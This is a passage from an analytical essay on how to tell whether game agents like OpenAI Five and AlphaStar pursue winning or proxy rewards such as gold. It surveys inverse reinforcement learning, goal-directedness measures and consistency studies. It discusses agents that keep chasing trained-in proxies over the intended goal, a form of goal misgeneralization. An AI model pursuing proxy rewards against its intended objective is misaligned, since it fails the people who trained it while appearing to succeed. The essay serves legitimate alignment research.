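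The first stage could also interfere with learning in the second. If both objects were red, the agent came to favour red even more strongly and learned much less about the new shape. Something similar might happen in Dota 2, though this is speculation. The winning team usually has more gold and has destroyed more towers, so an agent that already pursues gold and towers can earn the reward for winning without learning much about the ancient. If so, the order of training would matter somewhat for OpenAI Five, which began with a horizon so short that winning hardly counted.

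Brown and Young's result doesn't show that OpenAI Five would have kept pursuing gold after OpenAI stopped rewarding it. In the runs behind this finding, the second set of mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never had to give up its old target. But every Dota 2 match contains gold, and if OpenAI had continued training on wins alone, OpenAI Five would have lost some matches by farming at the wrong moment. A preference should last longer when training never tests it. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one kind of network.

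How long a proxy earned reward may also affect whether an agent keeps pursuing it after the reward stops. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a way to measure this in a simulated agent that can press a lever or take leisure. Pressing the lever has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and leisure earns 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 rounds, the lever stops earning anything and leisure becomes more rewarding. After another 750 rounds, the researchers measure how likely the agent is to press the lever. In Dota 2, a tester could vary how long the agent earned reward for gold before the reward stopped.

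### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains how training could produce such leftovers. On his account, a reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts that recognize rubbish and steer towards the bin. The agent need not represent the reward, let alone value it. Training could strengthen a tendency to choose actions because they bring reward only if the agent already made some choices for that reason.

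Turner argues that favouring agents that earn a lot of reward need not eventually produce agents that aim at reward, because training favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the goal is the only red object in the level, training for reward also trains the agent to reach red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about many other things.

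The small games support this part of the argument well. An agent that had only earned reward at yellow lines went for a yellow gem, and agents trained to reach coins ran past them. The comparison with evolution is less informative. It shows that selecting for something can fail to produce an agent that aims at it, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and evolution works very differently from PPO.

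Turner also considers the mathematical proofs that some learning methods reach the policy with the highest return. These proofs require the agent to try enough of its options, and he argues that agents in the real world never do. His argument is weaker for games, because OpenAI Five could lose millions of matches without serious consequences, and a policy trained long enough on varied positions may behave much like one that maximizes its reward. In CoinRun, for example, the agent increasingly did what the reward favoured as the separating levels became more common. Still, OpenAI Five's poor responses to split attacks suggest that training had not made it a perfect maximizer.

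*When is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern's opposing view, which is easiest to defend for programs that predict the reward of possible actions and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. PPO doesn't build such a program, but a network trained with it might learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban networks did. But a learned planner need not aim at reward, and the Sokoban planner seems to favour short routes without adding up the penalties for steps.

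Part of the disagreement is about words. The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure by which it succeeds or fails. An agent that keeps learning while it acts uses both, but once it stops learning, the measure no longer affects which states it pursues. OpenAI Five's training increased shaped reward, so shaped reward was the target of the training process. During the match against OG, the network was no longer learning, and its aims, if it had any, depended on what training had already instilled in it.

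Turner's argument therefore barely weakens the second of the three hypotheses. It counts against an agent that values the reward signal itself, but not against one that pursues gold and towers. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, and gold led to reward in every match, we should expect the agent to have some tendency to seek gold. Turner says in a footnote that reward shaping is the most prominent counterexample to the idea that a reward specifies what is ultimately worth having. OpenAI's developers never thought gold was worth having for its own sake, but this does not show how the network came to treat it.

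The argument also gives looser predictions than assuming a perfect reward collector does. A perfect collector beside a safely exposed ancient would delay the win exactly when delaying earned more reward. An agent shaped by past rewards might delay or finish, depending on which actions had usually earned reward in similar positions. The maze network suggests testing for the difference by placing some creeps just across a cliff, close in a straight line but a long walk away. A win-seeker and a perfect reward collector would both account for the length of the walk. If the heroes set off for those creeps more readily than for others an equally long walk away, they would be responding to straight-line distance, as the mouse did with cheese behind a wall.

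## Measuring which objective best explains an agent's behaviour

A tester who recorded thousands of an agent's choices, such as between near and far creeps or between a barracks and the ancient, would still have to decide which aim explains them best. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour. Measures of goal-directedness take a particular objective and calculate how well it predicts the agent's actions. Nobody appears to have published either kind of analysis for OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, but work on simpler problems shows roughly what such an analysis could establish.

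### Many rewards fit the same play

The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 proposed choosing the reward under which the observed player's policy beats every alternative by a clear margin. A rule like this is necessary because too many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is always zero makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any match of Dota 2.

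Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity arises because the observer has seen the agent only in environments where different rewards favour the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that observing the agent in varied environments can remove this second kind. If the observer may choose any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

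In Dota 2, an observer might change the rules so that gold buys nothing and watch whether the heroes still farm. But this approach assumes that the agent plays well for its own reward in each new environment. OpenAI Five learned under the normal rules and no longer learns, so it might still farm in the altered game regardless of its objective.

Potential-based shaping is harder to detect. It leaves the best policies unchanged, so perfect play can't reveal whether the player received it. A player who makes random mistakes may not reveal it either. If Q(s, a) is the return expected from action a in state s, shaping with a potential Φ changes it to

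Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in the state loses the same amount, so the differences between actions don't change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) partly solves this problem by showing that, for agents also rewarded for keeping their actions random, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors. The shaping formula contains the discount factor, so a term that cancels out under one generally won't under another. OpenAI trained copies of one agent with different horizons, which is roughly the data this method requires, though none of the copies played perfectly.

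OpenAI's shaped reward doesn't follow the shaping formula and can change what the best player would do, so an observer could in principle detect its effects.

### A mistaken win-seeker or a skilled gold-seeker

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both make mistakes, which makes their objectives even more ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a player by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including errors. The pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy. They prove that any reward can fit any policy by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

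Suppose a hero farms beside an exposed ancient. At least four descriptions fit:

- It wants gold and plans well.
- It wants to win but overestimates how much more gold will help.
- It wants to avoid gold and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Watching the hero in more environments doesn't help, because each description can include whatever errors the new behaviour requires. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Turning a sensible pair into its absurd opposite takes only two minus signs, and the pair with no reward needs little more than the policy itself. Program length depends on the programming language, but they argue that the problem remains in any reasonable one. An observer therefore has to assume something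 about which actions are mistakes.

A game agent's objective is easier to infer than a person's because the developers know how they trained the agent. Nobody would expect reinforcement learning to produce a hero that wants to avoid gold and always fails. But developers can't tell from the training alone whether an agent wants gold and collects it skilfully or wants to win and overestimates how much gold helps, which is the distinction that matters here.

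### Scoring a candidate objective

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, explicitly assume that the agent makes mistakes at random, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. They apply their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, to a candidate objective such as winning.

1. Calculate Q(s, a), the expected value for that objective of taking action a in state s.
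2. Predict the action of a noisy player who pursues the objective:

   p(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

   where the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the player acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.
3. Find the β whose predictions fit the agent's actual choices best.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that these predictions gave to the actual choices, and subtract the same figure for random guessing. For several decisions, add up the results.

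In the paper's example, a mouse moves left or right, and one direction leads to cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

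Fitting β also makes the units of the objective irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of cheese would raise the average logarithm from −0.13 to −0.018, making the second mouse look more goal-directed. Fitting β is therefore useful for OpenAI Five, whose training system kept rescaling its rewards.

### Winning against collecting gold

The same calculation can compare two objectives. Suppose a hero repeatedly chooses between attacking and farming. In most positions, the same action is better for both winning and gold. In the rest, called conflicts here, attacking is better for winning and farming is better for gold. For each objective, the better action is worth 1 and the other 0. In every position, the hero has an 80% chance of choosing the better action for winning.

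| Share of positions that are conflicts | Score for winning | Score for gold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 1% | 0.193 | 0.185 |
| 10% | 0.193 | 0.120 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 0 |

With 10% conflicts, the hero chooses the better action for gold in 80% of the other positions and 20% of the conflicts, or 74% overall. The score for gold is therefore

0.74 ln 0.74 + 0.26 ln 0.26 + ln 2 ≈ 0.12.

If the two objectives never conflict, they make the same predictions, so no number of matches would favour either. If they conflict in just 1% of decisions, a thousand decisions contain about ten conflicts, which on average make the record of the agent's decisions several thousand times more probable under winning than under gold.

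If every position were a conflict, the score for gold would return to 0.193. The measure allows β to be negative, so an agent that reliably avoids gold scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than random would fix this.

In real positions, two objectives can favour the same action by different amounts. If attacking matters greatly for winning but only slightly for gold, a noisy win-seeker should attack more often than a noisy gold-seeker. The hero's mistakes then give some evidence about its objective even when both objectives favour the same action. How much evidence they give depends on whether the agent really makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

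### A test in which the fitted reward beat the real one

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent walks from one top corner to the other while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. It receives 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers used policies that usually make the best move for this reward, and varied how often the policies acted at random. They applied the measure to the real reward, then used a neural network to search for the reward that best predicted the moves.

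| Chance of a random move | Score for the real reward | Score for the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall as the moves become more random, as they should. But at 10% randomness, the reward the policy was built to pursue scores less than a tenth as much as the substitute. The likely reason is that these policies step towards the cliff as readily as they waste a harmless move, while the measure assumes that costly mistakes are rarer. So the objective that best predicts an agent's behaviour need not be the one that produced it. OpenAI Five repeatedly made the same costly mistake against teams that split up to attack. This would greatly lower the score for winning, even if the agent was trying to win.

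In another experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score of the best policy for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies can reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. Similarly, almost any hero gains some gold, so gaining some is weak evidence that the hero is pursuing gold.

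MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that complicates the search for proxies. If an agent's actions affect the final result only through certain intermediate quantities, the agent scores at least as high for the best-fitting objective about those quantities as for the best-fitting objective about the result. In Dota 2, for example, what a hero does now can affect the result only through the complete state of the match one minute from now. Even an agent that pursues only the win would therefore score at least as high for some objective about that state as for winning. Gold alone doesn't meet the condition, because actions also affect the result in other ways. An open-ended search is bound to find some nearer objective that fits at least as well as winning, so a tester should choose specific objectives beforehand.

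### Goals against habits

To test whether an agent is a bundle of habits, a tester has to compare objectives with both habits and random guessing as explanations of its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a moving object is an agent, which acts to reach a goal, rather than a device, which reacts to its inputs by a rule. Both possibilities start at 50%, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after every move.

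The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent is defined as something that takes the shortest route to a balloon, with occasional errors, and a device as something that chooses its move from its previous move and the contents of the square in front of it. The method classified an object that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified an object that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. It also classified an object as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach without aiming for it.

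Orseau and colleagues also tested an object that set off for one balloon and then went to another. The device explanation fitted better when they assumed an agent could have only one goal, but the agent explanation fitted much better when they allowed occasional changes of goal. Similarly, the maze network that went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others might look like a set of habits to a tester who assumed it could have only one goal.

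They suggest that AlphaGo's policy network can usefully be described in terms of goals even when it plays without searching ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. The same argument applies to OpenAI Five, but it doesn't settle which goal to name, since "it wants gold, towers and victory" is also short.

The comparison also depends heavily on which habits the tester allows a device to have. Orseau and colleagues' devices used only two pieces of information, far fewer than OpenAI Five observes. With enough habits, a device can reproduce any behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if the question is only which of two stated objectives better predicts a set of choices, but it is a fair objection to any single score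 of goal-directedness.

The same paper criticizes a method by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal values whether it had been trained on sparse or dense rewards. They took sparse rewards as the sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier would suit OpenAI's win-only and shaped-reward agents. But it would identify the reward that trained a network, which the developers already know, and would not show what the network pursues.

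### Applying the measure to the two game agents

For OpenAI Five, a tester could again start from saved positions. Most single actions hardly affect either objective, so the tester could reduce the choice in each position to a few large options, such as attacking the ancient, destroying a barracks or farming. Playing out each option many times and averaging the match results and the shaped reward would give an estimate of Q for each objective.

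Estimating each option's chance of winning takes a lot of play. If two options differ by two percentage points, the tester needs about 5,000 continuations of each to bring the standard error of the difference down to one point. For 1,000 positions with two options each, that means 10 million continuations, which at ten minutes each would contain as much play as about two million full matches. Positions near the end of a match take less play, and the objectives also conflict most clearly there.

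Even this is a shortcut, because it takes the agent's later play as given. The full measure requires predicting how an agent noisily pursuing each objective would continue, which in Dota 2 would probably mean training a new agent for every objective. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their method may be intractable in large environments.

In some positions, the heroes can safely destroy a barracks before the ancient. Shaped reward favours the barracks, while an agent that cares only about the result is indifferent and should choose each option half the time. If OpenAI Five took the barracks in 90% of those positions, winning would score 0 and shaped reward 0.37. A simple habit of attacking any barracks in reach would also score 0.37, so the tester would need other positions to rule it out.

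For AlphaStar, the baseline should be the human-imitating network instead of random guessing, to show how much the pursuit of winning explains beyond resemblance to people. Suppose AlphaStar builds a second gateway in 80% of the positions where doing so wins more often. Measured against random guessing, the prediction from winning scores 0.19. But if the imitating network also builds the gateway in 80% of those positions, human habit predicts AlphaStar's choices just as well. If the imitating network builds it in only 30% of them, the prediction from winning beats the prediction from human habit by 0.53.

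Published replays aren't enough for any of this, because the method needs to run other policies in the game. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to human players, notes that most such methods require a simulator or access to the player's policy, both of which take a lot of resources in large games. *STARDATA* (2017), a dataset of StarCraft games, proposes inverse reinforcement learning as one use of its data but says that hidden information and the huge number of states and actions make it difficult.

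More recent work on games has addressed easier questions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) uses a small StarCraft fight in which two units face one stronger enemy. One unit has the true reward, and the other infers a reward from the first unit's behaviour to cooperate with it. The researchers already know the true reward, and they judge the inferred one partly by how often the pair wins. An inferred reward that differs from the true one could still pass that test if both lead to the same tactics.

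*Scouting By Reward* (2026) learns a separate reward for each of several esports professionals and uses it to find players with a similar style. Presumably all the professionals want to win, but their learned rewards differ because the method captures how each one plays. A reward learned from AlphaStar's games could likewise reflect the style it picked up from human players more than its goal.

### Consistency is a separate question

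How consistently an agent acts doesn't show whether it is pursuing the right objective. Suppose a tester restarts the same position 100 times, and attacking the exposed ancient is the right choice. One agent takes the barracks first every time. Another attacks the ancient 70 times and wanders off in various directions the other 30.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of failure in language models with the formula

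error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the agent's average behaviour and the target, and variance is the spread around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". If attacking the ancient counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the agent that always takes the barracks has an error of 1, all from bias. The erratic agent has an error of 0.30, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 70%.

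The researchers gave models science questions, general knowledge questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

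Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, objects that the measure ignores the size of the error. An agent that attacks the ancient 99 times out of 100 has an incoherence of 99%, although it hardly ever fails. A rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments on reasoning length don't establish the conclusion. The study's comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this, but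 the longer attempts may be those in which the model had already gone wrong.

The study has limited bearing on OpenAI Five. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were essentially correct, and they expect bias to dominate as models improve if the training objective differs from the intended one. OpenAI deliberately used a shaped reward that differs from winning. The study's networks learned by imitation, while OpenAI Five trained on situations its own mistakes had produced, so it had more opportunity to learn to recover from them.

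Randomness can also be good play in StarCraft II. If an opponent can prepare for any opening it expects, an agent trying to win should vary its openings. The variance in AlphaStar's build orders would then look like incoherence even though it helps the agent win. The tester should measure how much the agent's win rate from a given position varies, and ignore its choice of opening.

### Falling short of what the agent can do

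A weak player who tries hard can do worse than a strong one who is distracted. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with the best result its own abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

Researchers asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. The models took fewer measurements when building a tower than when measuring was the whole task, and most built worse towers than they could have, judging by abilities the researchers estimated from the separate parts of the task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and they ranked in a similar order across tasks. Encouraging instructions helped only a little. The models date from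 2025 or earlier, so the specific scores are out of date.

A tester could do the same with OpenAI Five by removing all creeps and barracks near an exposed ancient, measuring how often the heroes win, then restoring the creeps and barracks and measuring again. Suppose the heroes win 98% of matches without them and 95% with them, and random play from the same position wins 40%. Their goal-directedness towards winning is (95 − 40)/(98 − 40), or about 0.95. If the heroes stop for the barracks but still win 98%, the score is 1, so this measure can't detect pursuit of a proxy that doesn't lower the win rate.

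Everitt and colleagues also measured only the goal stated in their instructions, and OpenAI Five received no instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of the model's internal state. In its tests, irrelevant cues resembling a goal affected the agent's behaviour, while changes to the task that kept its difficulty the same did not. A tester could make both kinds of change in Dota 2. They could mirror the map, which shouldn't matter to an agent with a stable aim, or add a barracks beside the path to the ancient, with no reward attached and no effect on the match.
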